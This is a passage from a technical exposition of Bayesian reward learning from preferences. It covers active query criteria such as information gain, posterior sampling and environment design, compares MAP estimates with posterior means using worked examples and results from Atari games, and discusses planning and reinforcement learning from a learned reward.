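For their driving simulator, Sadigh and colleagues chose queries by volume removal. Each answer multiplies the density of every weight vector by its likelihood, which removes some of the total. If $p$ is the learner's predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, the answer "first" leaves a fraction $p$ of the total and "second" leaves $1 - p$. The expected amount removed is

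$$p(1 - p) + (1 - p)p = 2p(1 - p),$$

which is largest when $p = 0.5$. The learner also composed the trajectories itself, by optimising the cars' movements, instead of picking from a fixed set. It learned faster than versions without active selection or without composed trajectories.

The criterion is flawed because it does not distinguish between two reasons for a prediction of 50 per cent. The hypotheses may predict different answers, in which case the learner should ask, or every hypothesis may predict that the person is equally likely to choose either trajectory. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query with two identical trajectories achieves the maximum score. Near-identical pairs, such as the merges at 24.9 and 25.1 mph, score almost as high. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice because the optimisation usually got stuck at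 a local optimum before it reached the highest-scoring query, which is useless.

The proof requires the probabilities of the two answers to add up to one. The simplified likelihood that Sadigh and colleagues used for sampling, $\min(1, \exp(y\, w \cdot \psi))$, does not meet this requirement. When the clips are identical, it equals 1 for either answer, so an identical pair removes no volume under that likelihood.

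### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the query whose answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the weights the most. Entropy, $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. The expected reduction equals

$$I(w; y \mid Q) = H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[ H(y \mid Q, w) \right].$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights, which comes from the person's own unreliability. A good query is therefore one whose answer the learner cannot predict but the person can give confidently. With $M$ samples $w_1, \ldots, w_M$ from the posterior, the learner estimates the gain as

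$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{y} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y \mid Q, w_m) \log_2 \frac{M\, P(y \mid Q, w_m)}{\sum_{m'} P(y \mid Q, w_{m'})}.$$

Choosing queries by information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal. For the merge with feature difference $(2, -1)$, the learner's uncertainty about the answer is 0.984 bits. The person's uncertainty is 0.527 bits under $w_A$ and 0.840 under $w_B$, an average of 0.684. The query's expected information gain is the difference, 0.30 bits.

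| Feature difference | Volume removed | Expected belief change | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$, identical clips | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 0.393 | 0 | 0 |
| $(2, -1)$ | 0.489 | 0.612 | 0.30 |
| $(4, -2)$ | 0.495 | 0.863 | 0.66 |

The $(1, 1)$ query can't distinguish the two hypotheses because the first merge has the higher reward by the same margin under both. Volume removal ranks the identical clips first. Wilson and colleagues' criterion, expected belief change, gives them a score of zero, so it avoided this problem five years before volume removal was applied to driving.

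In simulations with 100 random reward functions, Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing queries by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in all four tasks. They also gave people 15 queries from each method in random order, with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 watching a physical robot. Participants rated the information-gain queries as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and preferred the behaviour produced by the reward learned from the information-gain queries.

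*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compared three criteria for neural reward models: information gain, entropy and disagreement. Each learner chose from 150,000 possible queries. The entropy criterion picks the query with the most uncertain predicted answer. For two-way queries, this gives exactly the same ranking as $2p(1-p)$, so it is equivalent to volume removal. The disagreement criterion picks the query on which the sampled models' predicted winners vary most. It ignores the margin, so a feature difference of $(0.02, -0.01)$ splits $w_A$ and $w_B$ just as evenly as $(2, -1)$, even though the answer for the smaller difference provides only about 0.00004 bits.

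Information gain was the only criterion under which active selection matched or beat random queries for all five methods. Disagreement came second and entropy last. With information gain, the improvement over random queries was large for the ensemble and smaller but statistically significant for the Laplace approximation and last-layer MCMC. For PreferenceEKF, the Kalman filter method, the improvement was too small to rule out chance ($p = 0.077$). Dropout did slightly worse than with random queries, but that difference could also be due to chance. With crowd-sourced human answers instead of simulated ones, active selection did not beat random queries for any method.

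### Guarantees and when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that choosing the most informative query each time is nearly optimal. The learner would need at most about 2.3 times as many queries as the best possible series to collect 90 per cent as much information. Yet Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) write in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that information gain has no known guarantee.

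The disagreement comes down to whether the learner fixes its list of queries in advance. The theorem relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an answer adds less information on average when the learner already has others. That is enough for a fixed list, but a learner that chooses each query based on earlier answers needs returns to diminish after every possible answer, and they may not. For example, if $w_A$ has probability 0.95, the $(2, -1)$ query is expected to provide 0.07 bits of information. If the passenger unexpectedly picks the slower merge, the probability of $w_A$ falls to 0.756, and the same query is then expected to provide 0.24 bits.

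The learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues assign each query a cost, such as the person's time, and stop when no query's expected information gain exceeds its cost. If the merge with difference $(2, -1)$ is the only query available and costs 0.25 bits, the learner asks it once and then stops, because the expected gain from repeating it is 0.23 bits if the person answered "first" and 0.14 if they answered "second". It is hard to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues tuned the cost on 100 simulated users before testing it on 100 others.

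### Pairs that differ too much

Under the Bradley-Terry model, larger differences always make the person more reliable, which is why the $(4, -2)$ query in the table is worth more than twice as much as $(2, -1)$. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also struggle to compare options that have little in common. They represent a person's taste as an ideal point $w$ among the possible items. The person prefers whichever item is closer to $w$, but the noise in each judged distance grows with the distance itself:

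$$P(p \succ q \mid w) = F\left( \frac{\lVert w - q \rVert^2 - \lVert w - p \rVert^2}{\sigma_0 \sqrt{\lVert w - q \rVert^4 + \lVert w - p \rVert^4}} \right),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two items, $F$ is an S-shaped curve and $\sigma_0$ sets the noise level. If both items are far from the ideal in opposite directions, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and the answer approaches a coin toss.

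With a Gaussian posterior, the learner can construct a good query without scoring a large pool of candidates. It places the two items on opposite sides of the posterior mean, along the direction of greatest uncertainty, then uses a one-dimensional search to choose the distance between them. The best distance is moderate, with each item roughly as far from the posterior mean as the person's true ideal is likely to be. The model assumes that people become less reliable when comparing very different trajectories, which would need to be tested experimentally.

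### Asking several questions at once

Generating queries one at a time can leave the person waiting between questions. A learner can instead choose a batch of ten, collect the answers, and update the posterior once. Taking the ten highest-scoring queries does not work well because they are often nearly identical, so the answer to one makes the rest redundant.

*Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) uses a probability distribution that favours varied sets. For two queries with scores $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$ between 0 and 1, the usual form of this distribution gives the pair a weight of

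$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - s^2).$$

A pair of queries that each score 1 but have a similarity of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.10. Replacing one with a query that scores 0.8 but has a similarity of 0.2 to the other raises the pair's weight to 0.61. One version of the algorithm starts each batch with the query expected to remove the most volume, then adds others that are informative and different from each other.

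In their 2024 paper on batches, Biyik and colleagues report that this method clearly outperformed random queries, many of which were redundant, and choosing queries one at a time, which was slow. They also had ten people each answer 150 queries about simulated driving, in batches of ten chosen with a different rule for keeping the batches varied. About 70 answers were enough for the car to drive safely and sensibly. The participants had very similar driving preferences, so the study provides little evidence about how many answers a learner would need to tell unusual passengers apart.

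### Criteria aimed at behaviour

Information gain treats uncertainty about every weight as equally important. Suppose the learner knows neither how much the passenger values clearance nor how much they dislike tunnels, and the car will only drive on routes without tunnels. A question about tunnels could provide a full bit of information without ever affecting how the car drives.

In the method of Ellis and colleagues, the engineer chooses the measure on which reward functions should agree, $f(w, w')$. The learner then picks the query after which two random draws from the posterior are expected to agree most:

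$$\max_Q \sum_{y} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w, w'}\left[ P(y \mid Q, w)\, P(y \mid Q, w')\, f(w, w') \right]}{\mathbb{E}_{w''}\left[ P(y \mid Q, w'') \right]}.$$

The learner takes all the expectations over the current posterior. It reweights the posterior samples by the likelihood of each possible answer to approximate the posterior after that answer, so it does not have to run a new sampler for every candidate comparison. If all the reward functions that remain plausible are equivalent under the chosen measure, further questions have no value, however uncertain the individual weights are.

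Ellis and colleagues tested this in settings where the learner asks about one domain and uses the reward in another. In a simulation of a robot feeding a patient, the queries showed one model of robot arm and the learned reward was used on another. In a language task, simulated users compared comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, and the learned measure of writing quality was applied to a philosophy forum. The new criteria beat information gain in both tasks, and in a synthetic task with 15 features.

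These tests favour the new method because it used examples from the second domain and information gain did not. They show that such examples are valuable when the reward has to transfer, but not how much the method helps when the questions and the deployment involve the same kind of situation. In the language task, a criterion based on predicting answers did better than one based on ranking trajectories, even when the researchers scored both on ranking, so matching the criterion to the final measure was not always best.

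An earlier criterion, maximum regret, selects comparisons that help identify the best trajectory. As Ellis and colleagues describe it, the learner looks for two probable reward functions where the best trajectory for each scores badly under the other, then asks the person to compare those two trajectories. This avoids questions that cannot affect the final choice, but the learner must be able to find the optimal trajectory for any reward function it considers.

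### Posterior sampling

A learner can also choose queries without scoring them. In dueling posterior sampling, which Novoseller and colleagues introduced in 2020, the learner draws two hypotheses from the posterior, computes the best policy for each, and asks the person to compare trajectories from the two policies. The learner draws more plausible hypotheses more often, so its questions concentrate on behaviour that might be optimal.

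*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of dueling posterior sampling called Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL). It keeps one posterior over the reward and another over the environment's transition probabilities, and can start from existing recordings with preference labels. After the last query, it computes a policy from the MAP estimates of both. PSPL's guarantee covers only the final policy's simple regret, which is how far its expected return falls short of the best possible. Earlier analyses of dueling posterior sampling instead added up the losses over all the trajectories shown during learning.

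With a fixed number of recordings, $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per trajectory and $K$ queries, the regret is with high probability at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Four times as many queries halve the bound. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so regret can never exceed $H$, and the bound says nothing until $K$ passes roughly $S^2 A H$. For a tiny problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is already 8,000 queries.

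The full theorem adds a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of recorded comparisons. This factor is hard to believe as stated, and less credible than the dependence on $K$. With 200 comparisons from a near-perfect judge, 100,000 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the theorem gives a regret of about 0.001 after a single new query. Yet the recorded trajectories could have visited at most 8,000 of those states, and the theorem does not require them to have visited the important ones.

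PSPL can also waste questions. With two equally probable hypotheses, it draws the same one twice in 50 per cent of cases, and with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 it does so in 82 per cent. When this happens in a deterministic environment, the person may see two identical clips.

For larger problems, Agnihotri and colleagues replace exact sampling with a bootstrap. They randomly drop some of the comparisons, add noise to the prior, and compute a new MAP estimate, which they use as an approximate posterior sample. In two small simulated tasks, RiverSwim and mountain car, this version had lower regret than dueling posterior sampling, which also started from the recorded preferences. The results are averages over only five runs.

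### Designing the situation

Sometimes no pair of trajectories on the available road can separate two of the passenger's preferences. For example, if the faster merge always passes closer to other cars, comparisons can't separate the passenger's preference for speed from their preference about clearance. Comparisons on a road with an empty fast lane would, because a trajectory there can be faster without being closer to other cars.

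*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner design the environment as well as the trajectories. For a given environment, the learner samples weight vectors from the posterior, keeps a varied subset, and computes the best trajectory for each one. The paper calls this counterfactual reasoning, since each trajectory shows what the robot would do if those weights were right. The learner then finds the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain, and an outer loop of Bayesian optimisation searches for the environment that maximises this gain. In the three test domains, the search could adjust the wind around a lunar lander, the positions of objects on a table, or the surfaces of streets on a delivery route.

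With ten simulated users per domain, the correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for the delivery route. It passed 0.95 within 4 queries for the lander and 10 for the table. A baseline that explored around the behaviour favoured by the posterior mean levelled off at about 0.6. Removing either the designed environments or the counterfactual trajectories made learning slower or less accurate. But random trajectories in random environments were competitive on the delivery route, so elaborate optimisation is not always necessary.

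Twenty-five people then answered six queries per method in each of two tasks. In the delivery-route task, the median correlation was 0.78 with CRED, 0.57 with random trajectories in random environments, and 0.38 with the posterior-mean baseline. In the table task, the medians were 0.97, 0.75 and 0.51, but the difference between CRED and the random method was not statistically significant. Participants also found CRED's questions easier, perhaps because each trajectory was a sensible way to pursue some goal.

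Tung and colleagues told the participants which preferences to express, such as keeping a cup of coffee away from electronics. This gave the researchers a true reward to compare against, but people's own preferences are usually less clear to them than a written instruction. The method also needs a simulator that can alter the environment, and it must solve a planning problem for every sampled weight vector in every environment it considers.

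## The MAP estimate and its alternatives

After the last preference query, the learner has a posterior over reward functions, but most planners and reinforcement learning algorithms need a single reward function. The usual choices are the MAP estimate, which is often quicker to compute, and the posterior mean, which has a stronger theoretical justification.

### Finding the peak

The MAP estimate maximises the log-likelihood plus the log-prior. For a linear reward with $\beta = 1$ and a Gaussian prior of variance $s^2$ on each weight, gradient ascent repeats the step

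$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - q_i)\, y_i \psi_i - \frac{w}{s^2} \right],$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $q_i$ is the probability that the current weights give to the person's actual answer. Each answer pulls the weights towards the clip that the person preferred, and pulls harder if the current weights make the answer surprising. The prior pulls them back towards zero. Since this posterior has only one peak, small enough steps reach it from any starting point.

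If the passenger picks the faster merge in the merging query, which has feature difference $(2, -1)$, then with $s^2 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$ the weights go from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.2, -0.1)$, then to $(0.311, -0.156)$, and converge to $(0.471, -0.235)$.

The search is harder when the data are demonstrations, because each step requires the best policy for the current reward. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) proved that the posterior's gradient exists for almost every reward function. Their algorithm stores policies and reuses one whenever it is still optimal for the new reward, which made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. The posterior can have several peaks, so the algorithm may stop at a lower one.

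A learner that already has posterior samples can instead keep the one with the highest density, as Wilson and colleagues did. This works well with four weights, where the best of 1,000 independent samples from a Gaussian typically has about 96 per cent of the peak density. With 64 weights, however, the best of 10,000 samples is typically more than five standard deviations from the peak. The average of the same samples is only about 0.08 standard deviations from the true mean.

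### The prior as a penalty

Maximising the posterior is the same as minimising its negative logarithm,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + \exp(-y_i\, w \cdot \psi_i)\right) + \frac{1}{2s^2} \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

apart from a constant. The sum is the usual loss for maximum likelihood, and the last term is an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. Anyone who fits a reward model with an L2 penalty is therefore looking for a MAP estimate, whether or not they mention Bayes' rule. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, gives a penalty on the absolute values of the weights instead. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an earlier, non-Bayesian algorithm for learning from demonstrations computes a MAP estimate with this prior.

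If some weight vector ranks every pair as the person did, a longer vector in the same direction always fits the answers better. Without a penalty, there is therefore no maximum likelihood estimate, as with the single answer about merging. A vector that matches every answer always exists when the feature differences are linearly independent, which is common when a learner has fewer answers than features.

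The prior then determines the length of the estimate. After the single answer above, the MAP estimate and the posterior mean both point in the direction $(2, -1)$, but their lengths depend heavily on the prior variance:

| Prior variance $s^2$ | Length of MAP estimate | Probability it gives to the same answer | Length of posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.09 | 0.991 | 8.0 |
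| 10,000 | 3.87 | 0.9998 | 80 |

All six estimates lead to the same driving policy because they differ only in scale. Each implies a different level of reliability for the passenger, which can't be determined from one answer.

Brown and colleagues avoid the problem in Bayesian REX by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1. Their prior is flat over these vectors, so their MAP estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate among them.

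### Why the mean reward maximises expected return

Let $\Phi_\pi$ be the average features of the trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces. Under weights $w$, the policy's expected return is $w \cdot \Phi_\pi$. Averaging over the posterior gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\left[ w \cdot \Phi_\pi \right] = \mathbb{E}\left[ w \mid D \right] \cdot \Phi_\pi.$$

The right-hand side is the policy's return under the posterior mean weights, so the best policy for the mean reward has the highest expected return. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for problems with finitely many states and a separate unknown reward in each. Their proof also relies on the fact that, for a fixed policy, expected return is linear in the reward.

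Suppose that there are three reward hypotheses and the robot can follow only two policies:

| | Hypothesis 1 (probability 0.4) | Hypothesis 2 (0.3) | Hypothesis 3 (0.3) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Policy 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7.4 |

The MAP estimate is hypothesis 1, so a robot that relies on it follows policy 1. Policy 2 is better under the mean reward. Compared with policy 1, it earns 2 units less if hypothesis 1 is true and 7 more if it is false. Policy 1 would be better only if the probability of hypothesis 1 exceeded 7/9 (about 0.78). The MAP estimate is the best guess if the only aim is to name the right hypothesis, but it does not account for how much reward a wrong guess would lose.

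The argument for the mean requires a common scale for the rewards. If all the returns under hypothesis 1 were ten times as large, the person's preferences would be the same, but policy 1 would then have the higher expected return, 40.0 compared with 36.2 for policy 2. With a fixed $\beta$, averaging gives extra influence to hypotheses under which the person answers consistently, which further assumes that such a person also has more at stake.

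The equation also assumes that the environment's dynamics are known. Suppose a car earns 1 unit for each step it stays in a good lane, and its chance of staying there at each step is either 0.5 or 1, with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected return is 1.8 or 10, which averages 5.9, but using the average chance of 0.75 gives only 3.1. If the uncertainties about reward and dynamics are independent, the learner can still use the mean reward, but it has to average the returns over the possible dynamics.

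Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem too broadly. They measure how far a policy falls short of the best possible return from each state, combine the shortfalls with a $p$-norm, and conclude that optimizing the mean reward minimizes the expected loss for every $p$. The conclusion holds for $p = 1$, where the loss is the sum of the shortfalls, but it can fail for $p = 2$, where the loss is the square root of the sum of their squares.

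For example, suppose hypotheses A and B are equally probable, and there are two states with two actions each. In state 1, the left action falls short by 0.95 under A and the right action by 1 under B. In state 2, the left action falls short by 1 under A and the right action by 0.95 under B. The policy that maximises the mean reward goes left in state 1 and right in state 2, and its loss is 0.95 under either hypothesis. Going left in both states gives a loss of 1.38 under A and none under B, an average of 0.69. This doesn't affect the result for expected return, which is the measure most users care about.

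### The case for the MAP estimate

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages over every reward function, including those under which the observed behaviour is not optimal. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The reward is 1 at the right end, 0.1 at the left end and 0 in between, so the best policy always tries to move right. The learner sees the expert do this in every state and has to infer the two end rewards. The policy for the MAP reward matches the expert's, but the policy for the mean reward stays at the left end once it gets there.

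The prior in this example favours the MAP estimate. It consists of Gaussians centred on the true rewards, but Choi and Kim also restricted the rewards to between 0 and 1. This cuts off part of each Gaussian and moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54, while the peaks stay at the true values of 0.1 and 1. They repeated the example with a uniform prior, which doesn't have this flaw, and the policy from the mean reward did even worse, choosing the wrong action in two states.

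The mean fails here because the likelihood allows for mistakes by the expert. Choi and Kim point out that a given policy is optimal for exactly those rewards that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Any average of such rewards also satisfies them. If the posterior contained only rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, that policy would therefore be optimal for the mean reward too. If the expert is known never to err, the likelihood should rule out mistakes. Otherwise, departing from the expert's behaviour is sometimes the right choice.

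Choi and Kim also compared the MAP estimate with the posterior mean in simulated grid worlds, using the same prior and likelihood for both. With the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate led to better policies in all four settings that have results for both. Its shortfall was 0.16 against 2.21 for the posterior mean in one setting, and 0.77 against 0.90 in another. With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate led to better policies in three settings and a worse one in the fourth, where its shortfall was 1.63 against 0.35. The posterior mean was closer to the true weights in all four settings with the uniform prior, although the paper describes the MAP estimate as consistently better at recovering them.

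In a simulated car race, an expert who liked driving fast reached the goal in 20.4 steps on average. The policy from the MAP estimate took 24.8 steps, and the policy from the mean estimate took 33.0. Both estimates put about three times too much weight on high speed. The mean's error was slightly larger, so its car spent longer driving fast on the track before finishing. When the expert preferred to drive slowly, both estimates recovered the expert's policy.

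The theorem assumes an exact posterior and a correct likelihood, so these results don't contradict it. The sampler may not have run long enough to find the true mean, and the likelihood allowed for mistakes that the simulated expert did not make. The results do show that the MAP estimate can be the safer choice when the rest of the posterior is unreliable.

Even with an accurate posterior, the mean reward may not suit the actual person. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) sampled an accurate posterior in 100 random grid worlds, each with five short demonstrations. Under the true reward, the policy for the mean reward scored 75.4, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. Averaged over the posterior's rewards, the policy for the mean reward scored 112.1 and the best policy for the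 true reward scored 64.0. That policy went through states that the demonstrations had not covered. The posterior allowed for bad rewards there, and a learner could not have known that those states were safe.

### When the two estimates part

A Gaussian peaks at its mean, so the MAP estimate and the posterior mean coincide when the posterior over linear weights is Gaussian. They always coincide under Laplace and Kalman approximations, which are Gaussian by construction. The exact posterior also approaches a Gaussian as informative answers accumulate, provided that the queries can separate all the features. The two estimates can differ when the posterior is skewed or has several peaks, but they still lead to the same policy if one is a positive multiple of the other.

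The highest peak of the posterior may contain little of the probability. Suppose a weight has a 10 per cent chance of lying in an interval of width 0.01 and a 90 per cent chance of lying in a separate interval of width 1, with the probability spread evenly within each. The density is 10 in the narrow interval and 0.9 in the wide one, so the MAP estimate falls in the narrow interval and is probably wrong. Ramachandran and Amir consider the MAP estimate less representative than the mean when the posterior has several peaks. The mean may fall between the peaks and describe a reward function that nobody has, but the policy optimal for it still has the highest expected return.

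The MAP estimate also depends on how the engineer writes the parameters. Let $v$ be the number of units of speed that a passenger would give up for a metre of clearance, and suppose the posterior for $\log v$ is a standard normal distribution. It peaks at $\log v = 0$, so $v = 1$. If the engineer uses $v$ itself as the parameter, the same posterior peaks at $v = 0.37$. The peaks differ because equal steps in $\log v$ cover unequal ranges of $v$, so the density of $v$ is the density of $\log v$ divided by $v$. If a merge gains 0.7 units of speed and gives up a metre of clearance, the car would make it with $v = 0.37$ but not with $v = 1$, although the posterior beliefs are identical.

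The posterior mean of $v$ is 1.65 under either description. Averaging $\log v$ and converting back would give 1, so the mean also depends on which quantity the learner averages. But by the theorem, the learner should average the reward, because expected return is linear in it. The engineer has no similar argument for choosing which parameters to use for a MAP estimate.

When the hypotheses are discrete, the MAP choice can depend on how the engineer divides them. Suppose hypothesis 1 in the example above consists of two variants that give the same returns and have probability 0.2 each. Listing the variants separately makes hypotheses 2 and 3 the most probable, at 0.3 each. The MAP choice then switches to policy 2, while the expected returns remain 4.0 and 7.4.

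### Averaging policies instead of rewards

When the hypotheses are policies, as in Wilson and colleagues' method, averaging their parameters has no such justification, because expected return is not linear in policy parameters. Suppose a lorry is blocking the road and a softmax policy chooses between steering left, going straight and steering right. One hypothesis has weights $(4, 0, -4)$ for these actions and the other has $(-4, 0, 4)$. Each policy drives into the lorry about 2 per cent of the time. Averaging their weights gives $(0, 0, 0)$, a policy that chooses each action equally often and so hits the lorry a third of the time.

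Averaging the action probabilities works better here. The car then goes left 49 per cent of the time, right 49 per cent, and straight about 2 per cent. But if it draws a new action at every step, it may swerve left, then right, and still hit the lorry. Drawing one policy from the posterior and following it for the whole manoeuvre avoids this.

*Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (Masini, Viscardi and Baccini, 2026) compares policies by their action probabilities in problems where the reward is known but the dynamics are not. The algorithm draws a candidate from a posterior over optimal policies and adopts it if its average squared distance from other sampled policies is smaller than the current policy's. If any policy were allowed, the average of the sampled action probabilities would minimise this distance. The rule therefore tends to select typical policies, which need not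 have the highest expected return, because a small difference in action probabilities can reduce the return much more in some states than in others.

### Scores in five Atari games

Brown and colleagues compared the two estimates on preference data. For each game, they drew 200,000 samples from the Bayesian REX posterior, took a MAP estimate and a mean from them, and trained a policy on each for 50 million frames. The table gives the average true game score over 30 plays, with standard errors calculated from the standard deviations they report.

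| Game | MAP | Mean | MAP minus mean | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,870.3 | 5,504.7 | 365.6 | 521 |
| Breakout | 393.1 | 390.7 | 2.4 | 15 |
| Enduro | 135.0 | 487.7 | −352.7 | 17 |
| Seaquest | 606.0 | 734.7 | −128.7 | 10 |
| Space Invaders | 961.3 | 1,118.8 | −157.5 | 114 |

The differences in Beam Rider, Breakout and Space Invaders could easily be due to chance. In Enduro and Seaquest, the policy trained on the mean reward was clearly better. However, the 30 plays only measure how much one trained policy's score varies from play to play. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from the same reward, and Brown and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The result of three games to two is not evidence that one estimate is better, since one of them has to win at least three of five games if there are no ties.

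The paper is also inconsistent about which estimate performed better. A table in its appendix gives the same ten scores with the labels swapped, which would make the MAP estimate better in Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The appendix text on Enduro also describes the MAP policy as better, but the table it discusses agrees with the scores above.

That Enduro table is evidence that the original labels are correct. It reports each policy's average return over the posterior, which equals its return under the mean reward. The policy labelled "mean" had a return of 1,206.9, and the one labelled "MAP" had 395.2. If the labels were swapped, the policy trained to maximise the mean reward would have had a third of the MAP policy's return under that reward, and less than a policy from partway through training on the real game score. A failed training run could produce that result, but correct labels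 are the simpler explanation.

The large differences also depended on the features. When Brown and colleagues trained the embedding only to predict rankings, the two estimates scored 472.7 and 479.3 in Enduro, and 675.3 and 670.7 in Seaquest. In all five games they were within about 12 per cent of each other. The original difference in Enduro may reflect an unlucky combination of features, sample and training run more than a general weakness of MAP estimates. With 64 weights, the best sample is also likely to approximate the peak poorly, so the experiment probably compared a good estimate of the mean with a rough estimate of the MAP.

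## Producing behaviour from the estimate

Wilson and colleagues' learner can run its MAP policy directly, but an inferred reward function must first be turned into a policy by a planning or reinforcement learning algorithm. The choice of algorithm depends mainly on whether the engineer has equations for the environment's dynamics, somewhere the learner can practise safely, or only recorded trajectories.

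### Planning through known dynamics

Sadigh et al. and Biyik et al. model driving with equations of motion, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, which give the next state from the current state and action. A starting state and a list of actions then determine the whole trajectory. Trajectory optimisation searches for the list of actions with the highest return.

If $f$ and the reward $r$ are differentiable, the planner can use gradient ascent. Let $\lambda_t$ be the rate at which the return from step $t$ onwards changes with the state $s_t$. Ignoring discounting, and working backwards from $\lambda_H = 0$,

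$$\lambda_t = \frac{\partial r}{\partial s_t} + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\!\top} \lambda_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial a_t} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial a_t} + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\right)^{\!\top} \lambda_{t+1}.$$

One forward simulation and one backward pass give the gradient with respect to every action. Estimating it by changing one action value at a time would take 101 simulations for a 50-step plan with two controls per step.

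The output is a plan for one starting state, so the car has to plan again whenever the situation changes. The search can also stop at a local optimum. If the first guess passes the broken-down lorry on the left, small changes will never move the plan to the right, because every plan in between hits the lorry.

The planner also needs a prediction of what other drivers will do. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used a simulator in which each scene fixed the other car's trajectory in advance, so that car could not brake or make room. The researchers built a pool of 7,000 queries from 19 reward functions and 40 scenes, and every trajectory in it was optimal for one of the 19 functions. They had first discarded reward functions that encouraged crashing, since a planner following them would have produced crashes.

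### Reinforcement learning with new experience

Because no convenient equations describe an Atari game, Brown and colleagues trained their policies by trial and error, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy plays the game, and PPO estimates how much more reward followed each action than the policy usually collects from that state. PPO then makes the better actions more likely, but limits how much their probabilities can change in one update. The policy took ordinary game screens as input, and all its rewards came from the learned function.

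The trained policy can act in any state without further planning. Training takes a lot of experience. Each policy used 50 million frames, or about 230 hours of play at 60 frames per second, although simulated games run much faster. Using PPO also assumes that trial and error does no harm, which is true in a video game but not for a car in traffic, and that the learned reward is accurate in every state the policy reaches.

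### Reinforcement learning from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner labels every step of a set of recordings with its estimated reward, then trains a policy on the labelled data. Many offline algorithms estimate the expected return $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in state $s$. Their estimates for unrecorded actions are guesses, and the policy will favour any action whose return they overestimate.

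Conservative Q-learning discourages such guesses by adding a penalty at each recorded state and action,

$$\log \sum_{b} \exp Q(s,b) - Q(s, a_{\text{recorded}}).$$

Suppose the recorded action has value 1 and an unrecorded one has value 5. The penalty is 4.02, and lowering the unrecorded value to 1 cuts it to 0.69. Reducing the penalty therefore keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour. This is safer than PPO when the reward estimate is poor, but the method cannot be expected to find a good route that no recording contains.

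### Why optimisation finds the errors

The policy with the highest estimated return tends to be one whose return is overestimated. Suppose that 200 policies have the same true return. Half of them stay in states that the comparisons covered, and their estimated returns have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other half visit unfamiliar states, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among the familiar policies will be about 0.25 too high, and the highest among the unfamiliar ones about 2.5 too high. The learner will almost certainly choose an unfamiliar policy and get a lower return than estimated.

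A correct posterior mean would avoid this problem. If the features, prior and response model are all correct, a policy's return under the posterior mean reward equals its expected true return, however the learner chose the policy. Return estimates for unfamiliar policies would already have shrunk towards the prior. The MAP estimate has no such guarantee, and the posterior mean loses it if any of these assumptions fails.

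Brown and colleagues tested for this failure with a policy that never does anything. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the idle ship survives until the emulator times out after 99,994 steps and scores nothing. Policy D, the strongest of four policies they had trained partway on the real game score, scored 2,586.7. Yet the predicted mean return was 102.5 for the idle policy and 57.6 for policy D.

A tiny error in the reward was enough to put the idle policy ahead of policy D. The idle policy's predicted reward per step was 0.001, about a nineteenth of policy D's, but it lasted 34 times as long, so any reward above 0.0006 per step would have given it a higher total. Better recordings in these games also tend to be longer, so the rankings alone cannot show whether the player valued good play or only survival.

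The rest of the posterior showed that the idle policy was risky. Each sampled weight vector $w$ gives a policy the return $w \cdot \Phi_\pi$, where $\Phi_\pi$ is the policy's average features, which Brown and colleagues estimated from 100 plays. The 5th percentile of these returns, called the 5 per cent value at risk, was −1,557.1 for the idle policy and 31.5 for policy D. The posterior contained almost no information about whether a step of idleness was good or bad, and a hundred thousand such steps magnified that uncertainty.

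### When the warning is wrong

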